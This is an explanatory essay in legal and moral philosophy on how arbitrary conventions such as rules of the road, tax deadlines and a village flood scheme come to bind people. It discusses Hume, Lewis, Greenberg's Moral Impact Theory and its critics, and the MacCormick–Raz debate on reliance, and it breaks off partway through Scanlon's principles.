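# When reliance on an arbitrary convention creates binding obligations

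## Conventions, arbitrariness and obligation

A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where at least one other regularity could have served. Driving on the right is the standard example. Before any rule or custom existed, travellers had a duty not to run each other down, but no duty to keep right. Once custom or legislation has settled on the right and other drivers rely on it, driving on the left is wrong, even though a convention of keeping left would have been just as safe. According to Wikipedia's *Left- and right-hand traffic*, many places historically kept left and many others kept right, often within one country, and many of the countries that later switched their road traffic from left to right never switched their trains.

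Driving on the right does not become better in itself when people adopt it. Yet a scheme (a particular way of solving a shared problem) that morality left optional becomes one that people may not ignore, and all that seems to have changed is that somebody chose it and others followed it. How can that be enough to create a duty? Tax deadlines and property boundaries raise the same question, and the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg has built a theory of law on changes of this kind. One natural answer is that other people have acted on the expectation that the scheme will stay in place and will be worse off if it does not.

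Ferreira (2017), in *Limited Conventions about Morals*, describes cases in which people share moral principles that rule out some options without picking a best one, while the best act for each person depends on what the others do. His example is being served in a shop or a bar. In most shops, customers join a line and the cashier serves whoever reaches the front. In many bars there is no line, and customers go to the counter and try to catch the bartender's eye. Someone who queues in a busy bar may never get a drink, and someone who goes straight to the counter in a shop disrupts everyone else's plans and earns their disapproval. "Wait your turn" is a sound principle in both places, but it gives no guidance until there is an established practice for what counts as a turn. One customer can't fix this by privately making an arbitrary choice, since the others still can't tell what he will do.

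### The driving game

A coordination problem is a situation in which each person wants to do what the others do, and there is more than one pattern they could all follow. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to their own right or left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −10.

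| | Second driver keeps right | Second driver keeps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver keeps right | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| First driver keeps left | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing sides alone. The payoffs give no ground for preferring one to the other, so the first driver has to go by what she thinks the second will do. Let *p* be the probability, in her estimate, that he keeps right. Her expected payoffs are:

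- keeping right: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−10) = 11*p* − 10
- keeping left: *p* × (−10) + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 11*p*

Keeping right is better when 11*p* − 10 is greater than 1 − 11*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one half. The same calculation holds for the second driver. A worse crash would not change the threshold, because a crash is equally bad whichever side a driver chose.

The harm from a crash also affects whether she should drive at all. At *p* = 0.6 she should keep right, but her expected payoff is still −3.4. If staying at home is worth 0, going out is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. She therefore needs a well-settled convention to make driving worthwhile, even though a weak tendency among other drivers is enough to determine which side she should take.

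It is not obvious where such confidence could come from, because each person's reason for choosing an option refers to the other's reason for choosing it, as Verbeek (2008) explains in *Conventions and Moral Norms*. Yet people do manage to coordinate. In the late 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked Yale students where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place. A surprisingly large number named Grand Central Station, where most of them would have arrived in the city. The station stood out, although nothing in the formal description of the problem favours it. Precedent can also make an option stand out. Two people who have met at the station once have a reason to look there next time, and after enough successes each expects the other to go there and prefers to go there too.

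### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the first systematic account of convention in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He described a convention as "a general sense of common interest" that people express to one another and that leads them to follow certain rules. His example is two men rowing a boat, each of whom pulls because the other does, though neither has promised anything. Hume wanted to explain promising itself as a product of convention, so he could not use promises to explain convention. He thought that rules of property develop gradually, as people repeatedly find out how inconvenient it is to break them, and that languages and money develop in the same way.

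Hume returned to the subject in *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, an appendix to a later book. He compared the good done by kindness to a wall, which rises with each stone added, and justice to a vault, where each stone would fall without the others' support. A single act of kindness does good whatever others do, but one man rowing alone gets nowhere useful.

The American philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into an exact definition in *Convention* (1969). In the final version, which Verbeek reproduces, a regularity R in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if five conditions hold in almost every instance of that situation, and their holding is common knowledge in the group:

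1. Almost everyone conforms to R. Nearly all drivers do keep right.
2. Almost everyone expects nearly everyone else to conform. A driver rounding a bend takes it that oncoming cars will be on their own right.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way. No driver hopes for a collision.
4. Given that almost everyone conforms, almost everyone wants each further person to conform as well. A driver cares about the other cars' position on the road as well as her own.
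5. There is a rival regularity, R′, that people could not follow at the same time as R, and almost everyone would want each further person to conform to R′ if nearly everyone else already did. Keeping left is the rival here.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the notion.

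The fourth condition is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating alone but people may be content for someone else to deviate. Lewis excludes that possibility, and so excludes competitive games in which people can gain by breaking the rule. Other conditions have drawn objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's criticism that a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties although hardly anyone still sends them. Verbeek accommodates such cases by defining conventions through people's expectations about behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, and he drops the third condition so that the analysis can cover conflicts of interest. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the part of Lewis's account that later work has kept is the idea that conventions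 are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups.

### What makes a convention arbitrary

A scheme is "arbitrary" in this sense if someone chose it, or a group drifted into it, when several others would have served about as well. In his foreword to Lewis's book, the philosopher W. V. Quine called the keynote of conventionality "a certain indifference", and one of his examples was that a red light could have meant "go". An arbitrary scheme can still be useful, since drivers at a busy junction need signals even if it matters little which colour means "stop".

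Whether to have a shared rule and which rule to have are therefore separate questions. In the driving game, if each driver tosses a coin, they clash half the time and each can expect −4.5. Under either rule each gets 1, so having a rule is worth 5.5 to each driver, whichever rule it is. Hume made the same distinction for property. He wrote that the interests of society "absolutely required" that possessions be divided and secure, but that it was "pretty indifferent" which things went to which people, and that frivolous considerations often decided this. International law also separates the two questions for road traffic. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, a treaty, defines the direction of traffic as the right-hand side where domestic law requires drivers to let oncoming vehicles pass on their left, and as the left-hand side everywhere else.

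Keeping a rule can therefore matter even when the rule is arbitrary, because the choice between schemes is indifferent only until people settle on one. When everyone else on the road keeps right, a driver is 11 points worse off going left than going right. Hume noticed something similar in the courts. When neither public utility nor positive law settles a property dispute, judges look for precedents, and an earlier decision made without sufficient reason "justly becomes a sufficient reason" for the next one.

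Few real conventions have alternatives as evenly balanced as driving on the left or the right. Hume, in *Of Political Society*, described customs for which carriage should give way. Lighter carriages yielded to heavier ones, which he attributed to convenience. Travellers heading for the capital took precedence over those coming from it, and the only reason he could suggest was some notion of the great city's dignity. Verbeek observes that people could have called a cat almost anything, but that a 26-syllable name would be a worse convention than "cat". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some recent writers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. For the question of obligation, a convention is arbitrary enough if an alternative would have served about as well.

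People can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still follow conventions, because with comparable effort they could have learned a different language that did roughly the same job. This counts against Lewis's requirement that the existence of an alternative be common knowledge, but it doesn't challenge the requirement that an alternative exist.

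### Reasons, habits and reliance

A habit can look exactly like a convention from outside. Everyone in a street may drink coffee at breakfast, but not because the neighbours do. Verbeek remarks that some of Schelling's students may likewise have picked Grand Central Station because they admired the building. We can distinguish a habit from a convention by asking what people would do if they came to expect others to change. Drivers would switch to the other side of the road, while the coffee drinkers would carry on. Lewis later included this dependence on expectations in his definition of convention. As another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, one of his conditions is that believing others conform gives each person a reason to conform.

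A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. An obligation is more demanding, because someone who fails to meet it without an excuse is open to blame and often wrongs a particular person. A traveller has a reason to take an umbrella, but no one else can complain if she leaves it at home. Conventions do not always create obligations. In Verbeek's example, a skull-and-bones sticker conventionally marks a bottle of poison. Someone who instead writes POISON on the bottle in bright luminous letters departs from the convention, but he need not expect anyone to object, because he has still given other people the warning they needed.

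Most of the obligations at issue are pro tanto, meaning that they are real but stronger considerations can outweigh them. A driver who swerves left to avoid a child does what she ought to do, all things considered. She still has an obligation to keep right, which is why she should look for oncoming cars as she crosses and return to her side as soon as she can. Showing that reliance on a convention creates a pro tanto obligation would therefore not settle what a person should do, all things considered, in a given case.

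An expectation is a belief about what others will do. It becomes reliance when someone acts or plans on it and so will lose if it proves false. Someone watching traffic from a window expects the cars to keep right and is merely surprised if one does not. A pedestrian who looks only to the left before stepping into the near lane is relying on it. Hume says that once the rules of property are in place, I count on the secure enjoyment of my coat or my horse, and whoever takes it disappoints my expectations and does me a private harm as well as a public wrong. But he adds that there could be no such private harm if the rules were not already established. For Hume, disappointed reliance makes the wrong worse but is not the origin of the rule, and anyone who wants to ground the rule in reliance has to address his claim that the rule comes first.

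### From interest to obligation

Lewis tried to derive an "ought" from convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that anyone living under a convention will recognise that others expect and want him to conform, and that conforming serves his own preferences too. Other things being equal, a person ought to do what serves both his own preferences and other people's. So he ought to conform, and people who see him fail to do so will tend to reproach or distrust him. Gilbert replied that this shows at most that conventions tend to acquire the force of norms. Rational people could satisfy every clause of Lewis's definition of convention without regarding the regularity as a norm or enforcing it.

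Lewis's "ought" faces a further difficulty, because we can have a reason to do something without owing it to anyone. My neighbours and I might all prefer that I paint my front door green, which would give me a decent reason to paint it, but I would not owe it to them. Similarly, the payoffs in the driving game make it foolish to keep left when the other driver keeps right, but they do not make it a wrong against him. Suppose the first driver has an armoured truck and suffers nothing in a collision, so that a clash is worth 1 to her and still −10 to him. Her own interest no longer favours either side of the road, but if she drives into him on the left, his complaint is at least as strong as before. Her obligation therefore cannot have rested on her interest.

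Hume distinguished people's interest in justice, which he called the "natural obligation" to it, from the question of why they attach the idea of virtue to justice and of vice to injustice. He answered that question by appealing to sympathy with the public interest. People feel uneasy at injuries done to others, even distant ones, and extend the judgment to their own conduct. This explains why people disapprove of injustice, but it does not yet establish that the person who breaks the rule owed anything to the person he injured. Verbeek thinks Lewis's theory can show why it is rational to comply with a convention already in force, but he does not find in it a justification for the resentment that breaches provoke. For that he turns to trustworthiness and fairness, the virtues of a person who does not let down those who rely on her, neither of which appears in Lewis's five conditions.

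## What morality requires before and after an institution acts

Suppose a river is likely to flood a village of sixty households. The villagers could raise the embankment or dig a channel to carry the water away. Either plan would work if about forty households joined in, and either would take a household the same few weekends. Everyone in the village has a duty to help protect the others, but nobody yet has a duty to dig or to work on the embankment. A household that started digging on its own would leave its neighbours as exposed as before.

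The village council then chooses the channel, names the Saturdays for digging and threatens to fine any household that stays away. Soon most households expect most others to turn up. A household that now spends its Saturdays piling earth on the embankment does wrong, although the embankment would have worked just as well if the council had chosen it.

In *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, Greenberg draws this contrast with the terms *ex ante* and *ex post*. Morality's *ex ante* requirements are those that hold when we leave aside people's particular circumstances and past actions, and its *ex post* requirements are those that hold when we take all of these into account, including the actions of legal institutions. The difference is not simply one of timing, because even years after the council's decision we can ask what the villagers would owe one another apart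 from it. Morality would then require them to help but not to dig.

Before the council acts, households have a duty to help but do not yet have a duty to dig. Everyone can have a duty to help bring about some adequate scheme even when there is no particular scheme that everyone ought to join. At this stage, the duty to help may require a household to attend the meeting, argue for a plan and say what work it is willing to do. Greenberg gives several reasons why people do not yet have a duty to take part in any particular scheme. A scheme needs the efforts of many people, and no one has grounds to expect that enough of them will settle on the same one. Nothing determines which scheme people should join, and they have no mechanism for joining together.

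After the council acts, the villagers have the same general duty as before, but it applies to different facts. Creating a specific duty in this way is called triggering. Schaus (2015), in *How To Think About Law as Morality*, points out that triggering is familiar. What a man should do to support his wife's projects depends on which projects she takes up, and what he owes to the victims of a disaster depends on which disasters happen. Legal institutions can affect people's duties because they have an unusual power to shape people's circumstances.

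Staying at home is wrong only if the villagers have a genuine duty to dig, and an entry in the council's minute book is not enough to create one. Greenberg distinguishes genuine obligations, which bind people, from paper obligations. A sociologist who reports that Jews are obligated not to eat meat with milk is describing what Judaism treats as obligatory, and takes no position on whether anyone has the duty. Similarly, someone might say that Americans must file their federal tax returns by April 15 and mean only that American legal practice recognises such a requirement. A paper obligation is a fact about a group's practices, not a weak kind of obligation, so a person can agree that it exists while denying that anyone has a reason to comply.

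### How institutions change people's duties

Greenberg uses "moral profile" to mean all the moral obligations, rights, powers and permissions in a society. In *The moral impact theory of law* (2014), he argues that legislatures, courts and agencies alter this profile by changing the morally relevant facts. They can change what people expect, give people new options, or put the authority of elected representatives behind a scheme. When officials protect people from violence, for instance, they make it wrong for people to use violence themselves except in narrow circumstances.

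An institution can draw people into a common scheme by making one scheme salient, as Grand Central Station was for Schelling's students. It can also organize the work, for example by opening an office to collect money or appointing a foreman to hand out spades. And it can threaten free riders, who would enjoy the scheme's benefits while leaving the work to others. Each measure makes it more likely that many people will take part, and Greenberg thinks this likelihood can give each person a powerful reason to join in.

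The threat of a fine is therefore important even to villagers who don't need to be threatened themselves. A conscientious household may hold back because it fears it will be left to dig alone, and the fine removes much of that fear. But a household rich enough to pay the fine without noticing has the same duty to dig as everyone else, because the duty is not just a matter of avoiding the fine.

If fifty-five households are certain to come, they will finish the channel whether or not the fifty-sixth joins them, and its work will not make anyone safer. It is therefore hard to explain why that household should come by appealing to the duty to help others, but fairness explains it, because if the household stayed home it would enjoy protection that its neighbours had worked for. Greenberg counts fairness, the avoidance of harm, stability and the benefits of coordination among the considerations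 that bear on people's duties, and the village example shows why he needs more than one of them.

According to Greenberg, a decision has moral force when people had the opportunity to take part as equals in the system of government that reached it. If so, democracy, unlike the other tools, gives citizens some reason to comply as soon as the decision is made, whatever they expect each other to do. The philosopher Brian Leiter objects in the Leiter Reports post *Some questions and doubts about Greenberg's "Moral Impact Theory of Law"* that Greenberg presents the claim about equal participation as a general moral truth although many political philosophers dispute it. Even if Greenberg is right, democratic authority can't fully explain why arbitrary schemes become binding. Many rules of the road began as customs that nobody voted for, and it was still dangerous and wrong to drive against them.

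### When the words describe one scheme and people follow another

People usually follow the scheme that a legislature describes, but Greenberg invents a case in which they probably would not. A community faces a problem with several possible solutions and no agreement about which is best. The legislature enacts a statute whose words clearly specify scheme A, and officials set up a system of enforcement. But a subtly different scheme, B, becomes salient, and most people are likely to follow it. Perhaps a company that dominates the industry misread the statute early on, or some common psychological tendency makes people unlikely to stick to A.

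Suppose the village council's notice describes a channel north of the church, but the surveyor misreads it and pegs out a line to the south, where most households prepare to dig. A villager who has read the notice carefully could follow the council's words and go north on Saturday, but he would dig a short, useless ditch.

The general duty is to help solve the problem, and a person's efforts help only in a scheme where enough other people are also making an effort, which here is B. Fairness also favours B, since other people will be carrying the burden in that scheme. But there is a democratic reason to follow A, because the people's representatives chose it. Greenberg supposes that, on balance, the statute creates a genuine obligation to take part in B.

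He stipulates that balance, so his case does not prove that popular practice always defeats the statute. If the council could move the pegs in an afternoon, before anyone had started work, the villagers might do better to wait for the correction. They might also have reason to resist B if the southern line ran through the poorest family's garden. The case does show that people can have a duty to take part in one scheme while an unrepealed text picks out another.

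Many lawyers would say there is still a legal obligation to take part in A. Greenberg attributes this to the Standard Picture, the common assumption that the content of the law is whatever the authoritative texts mean. On his own view, the Moral Impact Theory, legal obligations are roughly the genuine obligations that legal institutions bring about by their actions, so the legal obligation is to take part in B. For the legal positivist H. L. A. Hart, the answer depends on what judges in that legal system have a settled practice of treating as decisive.

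Greenberg also doubts that the words of a statute always identify a single scheme. In *Smith v. United States*, the defendant had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the longer sentence for someone who "uses ... a firearm" in a drug crime applied to him. Trading a gun falls within the ordinary meaning of "uses", but Congress plausibly meant to communicate something about using guns as weapons. A judge can't choose between these meanings just by following a rule that the words decide. Greenberg thinks that the judge has to appeal to considerations such as democracy and fairness, and that she should then consider all the relevant values, not just those that favour a particular reading.

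### Announcement, expectation and reliance

An institution announces a scheme, people come to expect one another to follow it, and then they act on that expectation. These events often happen close together, which makes it hard to see which of them creates the duty. A planned change in the rule of the road separates them in time. Suppose a government announces in March that traffic will move from the left to the right at five o'clock on a Sunday morning in September. By August, nearly everyone expects nearly everyone else to change sides. On that Sunday, drivers set out relying on this expectation, and their lives depend on its being correct.

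The announcement does not by itself create a duty to keep right. Nobody should keep right in April, and the same could be true in September. If drivers had ignored the campaign and everyone knew that traffic would stay on the left, a driver who kept right at five o'clock would endanger people. An announcement isn't necessary either. If a false rumour had convinced everyone that the change was coming, and they had all been ready to act on it, keeping right would have been the only safe thing to do. An announcement that doesn't claim to bind anyone can be enough to start the process. Schaus notes that Greenberg discusses a legislature that merely suggests a solution to a coordination problem. The suggestion makes the solution salient, and people end up with a moral obligation to adopt it.

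On the road, expectation and reliance are hard to separate, because anyone who drives expecting others to follow the convention is immediately in danger if they don't. They are easier to separate in the village. On the Friday evening before the first dig, every household expects the others to come, but nobody has yet lifted a spade, bought tools or turned down other work. On Greenberg's account, each household already has a strong reason to go, because of what the villagers can achieve tomorrow if they all turn up. This reason doesn't depend on anyone having already lost anything.

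A month later, some households have sold their sandbags, and others have let the old embankment crumble because they expect the channel to replace it soon. If the rest now stop digging, these families will be worse off than if the council had never chosen a scheme, and their reliance gives them a particular complaint. Greenberg says in a footnote that working out the moral consequences of a legislature's decisions means asking whether people relied on them, how people understood them and whether the legislature reached them democratically. He treats reliance as one relevant fact among several, not as the source of the duty.

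So the duty may have more than one starting point. If democratic authority binds, it binds from the enactment. The reason to help where help will be effective begins when enough people are likely to take part, and those who relied have a complaint once they have acted and stand to lose. In the case of schemes A and B, the first of these reasons favours A and the second favours B. Anyone who bases the duty on reliance has to explain why the earlier reasons are not already enough, which is close to Hume's claim that the rule comes before the injury to the person who counted on it.

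### Details that morality leaves open

Taxation gives the institution a larger role. In *The Dependence of Morality on Law* (1993), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that morality is incomplete without law, and taxes are his best-known example. People who live in a society ought to contribute to its common expenses. But they can't work out what they owe from that principle alone, because a fair system could tax incomes, land or spending at many different rates. Until the law settles the matter, people have a duty to contribute but no duty to pay any particular sum.

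Honoré's tax example has the same structure as the village, with a general duty before the institution acts and a specific one after. It is less of a coordination problem, though, because one person's taxes still pay for something even if nobody else contributes, while a villager digging alone achieves nothing. The taxpayer learns how much he owes when the legislature publishes the rates, before he knows how many of his neighbours will pay. Expectations still matter, because it might be unfair to hold him to the full sum if almost everyone else were evading the tax. But the announcement does more to make the duty specific here than it does on the road.

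The idea is much older than Honoré. Thomas Aquinas held that human laws can derive from natural law in two ways. Some are conclusions from its principles, as a ban on killing follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others, which he called determinations, settle what a principle leaves open. Natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished, for example, but the particular punishment is a determination. Aquinas compared the lawmaker to a craftsman who must give the general idea of a house a definite shape. John Finnis revived this account in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). It suits arbitrary conventions well because it allows a lawmaker's choice to be free within limits and still binding.

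Greenberg gives similar examples. Morality forbids sex with children but does not supply an exact age of consent, and it requires people to keep their promises but does not settle what remedy they owe when they break one. In his terms, the legislature alters the content of such a duty by making it more precise. He disagrees with Finnis about how a lawmaker's pronouncement makes law. As Greenberg reads him, Finnis thinks that the pronouncement gives the law its content, and that if the result has no moral authority it is law only in a lesser sense. Greenberg thinks that there is no law to assess until the pronouncement has had its moral effect. On the view he attributes to Finnis, the statute in Greenberg's example makes A the law, and we then ask whether A binds anyone, whereas Greenberg thinks that A was never the law.

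In the cases so far, morality has left a gap because several definite options were all good enough. There may also be gaps because the moral facts are vague. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, imagines a neighbourhood with no norms about how late a noisy party may go on. Noise at 8 p.m. is clearly permissible and noise at 3 a.m. is clearly not, but there is no millisecond at which it stops being permissible. Noise at midnight is a borderline case. The host doesn't know whether to feel guilty, and the neighbours are torn between tolerating the noise and resenting it.

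Suppose that Jones happens to stop her music at midnight, Smith does the same the next week, Bloggs follows Smith, and a regular pattern forms. On Dougherty's account, if the neighbours only grudgingly put up with the parties, it remains indeterminate whether noise at midnight is permissible. If they come to accept stopping at midnight as how things are done, and everyone knows that everyone accepts it, the indeterminacy disappears. By endorsing the convention, the neighbours have given up their claims against noise before midnight and bound themselves to stop by then, just as if the residents' association had voted for it unanimously.

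The regularity is the same in both versions, and presumably so are the expectations, since someone could plan her sleep around a midnight finish in either. Acceptance makes the difference, and it is not one of the three events in the road example. This matters most when a convention allows people to do something to others. Knowing that my neighbours will be noisy until midnight does not take away my right to object. On Dougherty's account, I can give up that right by using what philosophers call a normative power, the sort people use when they make promises or give consent.

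Dougherty himself says that this kind of explanation has limited scope. A neighbour who has said she wants early nights has not waived any claim, however many of the others have. She might still be bound if she accepts that the majority should decide such things, or if she stayed silent when she could easily have spoken up. When members of an oppressed group have learned to accept a degrading custom, their acceptance does not waive their claims against the people who benefit from it. People can waive only their own claims. Dougherty's example is abortion. If it is indeterminate whether a foetus at some stage is a person, a community can't make abortion at that stage determinately permissible by agreeing not to object, because the moral doubt does not come from the community's claims.

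### Arbitrary rules, evil rules and duties to undo

Greenberg's distinction between *ex ante* and *ex post* requirements explains how morality could require someone to file a tax return by April 15, even though the date is arbitrary. Apart from what institutions have done, morality does not require filing by any particular date (*ex ante*), but it may require filing by April 15 once a country's tax authorities have organized their work around that date (*ex post*).

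The same reply covers some rules that are worse than arbitrary. People can bind themselves by a less than fair agreement, which gives them duties they would not otherwise have had. Greenberg thinks flawed laws can bind in a similar way, given the unfortunate circumstances they help create, but he limits this claim. If a philosophy department divides its resources unfairly one year, that decision may affect what is fair from then on, partly because of the expectations it created. It does not follow that the department should apply the same unfair principle the next time it divides resources.

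Some rules are too bad to become obligatory in any circumstances. An agreement to murder someone creates no obligation to murder him, and Greenberg says the same of an evil statute. Since he identifies legal obligations with genuine ones, he has to conclude that truly evil norms can never be part of the law. This follows from his account of how institutions make law, not from a separate moral test that a law must pass. Leiter finds the conclusion wholly counterintuitive. Greenberg argues that true theories often have counterintuitive consequences, but Leiter replies that strange theories in physics were accepted because they explained and predicted things, and that he can't see what this one explains. As a claim about moral duty, though, the conclusion is hardly strange, since few people think that an order to persecute a minority gives anyone a duty to join in.

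Such an order may well create other duties, which raises a different objection. If a government persecutes a minority, people may acquire an obligation to shelter the victims and disobey the directives. That obligation exists because of what the government did, so a theory that identifies the law with the moral effects of official action seems to make resistance a legal duty. Greenberg replies that legal obligations have to come about in what he calls the legally proper way. He argues that legal systems are by their nature supposed to improve the moral situation, so creating obligations by making things worse, so that people have to repair them, is defective. One act can create both kinds of duty. In his view, Proposition 13, the 1978 ballot measure that restricted property taxes in California, made things worse and may have given people a moral obligation to try to repeal it, but it also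 gave them legal obligations about how to assess property.

Unwanted cases can arise even without a bad law. Schaus imagines a legislature that lowers the speed limit. Drivers then have a duty to go more slowly, and they may also have a duty to leave earlier for their appointments, but nobody would call the second a legal duty. He worries that "the legally proper way" names this problem more than it solves it, and Greenberg admits that he has no complete account. Schaus suggests that legal obligations are instead the moral obligations that legal institutions have the standing to hold people to. For example, the police may stop a driver for speeding but not for being late to lunch. Crummey also thinks that Greenberg's theory counts too many obligations as legal and has difficulty explaining what makes legal obligations distinctively legal.

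For arbitrary conventions, the duty that matters is the duty to take part in the scheme. Showing that an institution's choice changed people's duties is not enough, because the new duty may be to protest or to campaign for a different scheme.

### Moral effects and the law

Most of the controversy about Greenberg concerns the nature of law. The legal theorist Brian Bix, who reviewed the 2014 essay for Jotwell, observes that all sides accept that officials sometimes change people's moral rights and duties and sometimes fail to. The dispute is over whether the word "law" applies when officials act, or only once their action has changed what people morally ought to do. Bix prefers to keep the questions "what is law?" and "what is morally required?" apart, and Leiter agrees. Leiter adds that a theory of law should help people see that a legal command may not bind them morally, which is harder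 if legal obligations are moral obligations by definition. Bix grants that those who separate the two questions need to explain what a "legal obligation" is, if it isn't a moral one.

Watson's *In Defense of the Standard Picture* (2022) divides the theory into two claims. The first is that the actions of legal institutions can affect moral norms, as when a traffic regulation coordinates drivers' expectations and so creates a moral obligation to drive in a certain way. Watson calls this uncontroversial. He rejects the second claim, that this moral effect is identical to the content of the law. He says that lawyers and judges seldom argue about moral effects when they work out what a statute requires, and that they agree more often than they would if the answer depended on a moral argument.

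Greenberg partly answers this by distinguishing what ultimately determines the law from what determines it in ordinary practice. In a particular country, fairness, stability and democracy might together make it right for the words of a statute to settle what the law is. A lawyer there could read the text and never mention morality, although moral reasons would explain why the text mattered. This accounts for some of the agreement between lawyers, but only where moral reasons do favour following the text, and people may also disagree about whether they do.

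Critics have also questioned how strong the duty is. Greenberg tentatively suggests that legal obligations are obligations all things considered, meaning what a person should do once everything has been weighed. Schaus describes the only coach of a child's soccer team, who leaves for a game in good time but hits terrible traffic and arrives with minutes to spare. The space he finds has a "No parking" sign. Perhaps he should park there and accept the ticket. If so, Greenberg's suggestion implies that he had no legal obligation to keep out of the space, which is hard to believe. Watson makes the same point with an ordinance against parking on city streets after a snowfall, which a driver may have good reason to break in an emergency. Both critics suggest that pro tanto obligations, which can be outweighed, would fit the theory better. The duty to follow a convention should be pro tanto too.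 Otherwise, a villager who missed a Saturday to take his daughter to hospital would have had no duty to dig that day.

Köpcke (2023), in *On Moral Impact and Legal Practice*, writes that the theory has "both staunch supporters and fierce critics". Monti (2021), in *On the Moral Impact Theory of Law*, argues that Joseph Raz, a leading positivist, held a version of it. A person can reject the theory and still accept the before-and-after distinction. Someone who thinks that the words of a statute fix the law will say that the law in Greenberg's example requires A. She can add that citizens morally ought to take part in B, because their neighbours are doing so and their help will do some good there. She and Greenberg would then disagree about whether those citizens are breaking the law, but not about what they should do.

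## How reliance on an arbitrary scheme can create a duty

The family in the flood village that sold its sandbags has a complaint if its neighbours stop digging the channel. The reliance argument tries to get from complaints of this kind to a duty to follow the scheme:

1. Whatever conventions exist, a person has a pro tanto duty not to cause others serious loss by defeating reliance that he invited or helped to make reasonable.
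2. Other people rely on him to follow the scheme, and he invited that reliance or helped to make it reasonable.
3. If he departs from the scheme, they will suffer serious loss because they relied on him.
4. Nothing else he could do, such as warning or compensating them, would protect them adequately.
5. So he has a pro tanto duty to follow the scheme.

Where traffic keeps right, a pedestrian may look only to the left before she steps into the near lane. A driver on the wrong side of the road would hit her from the right. By keeping right in the past, he has helped to make her confidence reasonable. He can't warn her in time, and no payment would make up for killing her, so he has to keep right.

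Only premise 1 is a general moral principle. The other premises mostly describe circumstances that an arbitrary choice can bring about. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, therefore treats the argument as a case of triggering. When people make plans that will go badly unless others follow the convention, the duty not to harm people becomes a duty to conform.

### Why arbitrariness makes no difference

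The harm a driver would do by keeping left where others keep right depends on where the other cars are, not on how they came to be there. It is therefore no defence that a convention of keeping left would have been just as safe. The same argument works with "left" and "right" swapped, so drivers in Britain and France have opposite duties for the same reason.

Arbitrariness can even make people more dependent on the practice. When two options are equally good, people can't work out what others will do by comparing them, as they could if one were plainly better, so they may have to rely entirely on what others have done so far.

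### MacCormick's rope and Raz's reply

A version of premise 1 appears in *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers* (1972), a pair of papers in which the legal philosophers Neil MacCormick and Joseph Raz disagreed about promises. MacCormick argued that promises bind us because it is wrong to let people down after leading them to rely on us, whether or not society has a practice of promising. He rejected the view that the words "I promise" create an obligation only because such a practice exists, with rules about what those words count as. He accepted that something like this is true of selling a house at auction, which makes no sense without laws of property.

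In MacCormick's main example, which involves no words, Jones has been swimming at the foot of a cliff and has not noticed how fast the tide is rising. He might still reach the path to safety if he sprinted along the beach. Macdonald, who is walking along the cliff top with a long climbing rope, lowers it to him. Jones waits for the rope, and by the time it arrives he can no longer reach the path, so he starts to climb. According to MacCormick, Macdonald must now hold on until Jones reaches the top, even if he could save one or two other people by letting go. This duty does not depend on Macdonald's society having a practice of making promises by lowering ropes.

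MacCormick's principle is that if someone intentionally or knowingly induces another person to rely on him, and she acts in a way that could turn out badly for her, he is obliged not to disappoint her reliance. He defended this by appealing to a more general duty not to cause preventable harm. For example, Macdonald can harm Jones by lowering a rope and then letting go, though neither act alone would have done the same harm.

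Suppose Macdonald had chosen arbitrarily between two equally strong ropes, picking up the red one because it was nearer. Once Jones is hanging from the red rope, Macdonald can't justify letting go by saying that the blue one would have held just as well.

Raz agreed that people might be able to bind themselves by promises without a social practice, but he thought MacCormick had described something other than promising. He imagined Harry telling John that he will almost certainly offer him a lift tomorrow, and that John would be wiser to rely on this than to make other arrangements, but that this is only advice. Harry intentionally induces reliance without making a promise. In another example, Colin promises David a million pounds on David's twenty-first birthday but doesn't want him to rely on it. He begs David to behave until then as if he had not promised, because looking forward to the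 money would ruin David's character. Raz also pointed out that promises bind people before anyone has relied on them. He thought they do so because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves and give others rights if they wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of this kind normative power theories. They hold that promisors create obligations directly and not by raising expectations.

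Raz's cases are good evidence against a reliance theory of promising but much weaker evidence against premise 1, because a driver who keeps right has not promised anyone anything. Raz accepted that estoppel, the legal doctrine that can stop people from going back on an understanding others have acted on, rests on MacCormick's principle. He denied only that the duties it creates are voluntary obligations like a promisor's, and the duty to follow a convention isn't usually voluntary in that sense either.

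Harry's case raises a doubt about how much the principle requires. Suppose John cancels his taxi, and at breakfast Harry decides to stay at home. John knew he was taking a risk, but Harry should at least ring him. It doesn't follow that Harry must drive him to town.

### Scanlon's three principles

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished duties of these different strengths in *Promises and Practices* (1990) and later in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to *The value of a promise* (1992), his theory grew out of two older ones. Expectation theories hold that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints the expectations the promise created, and reliance theories appeal to what people did because of the promise. Three of Scanlon's principles matter here:

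- Due care: people must take care not to give others reasonable but mistaken expectations about their conduct, if they have good reason to think that those others will lose significantly by relying on them.
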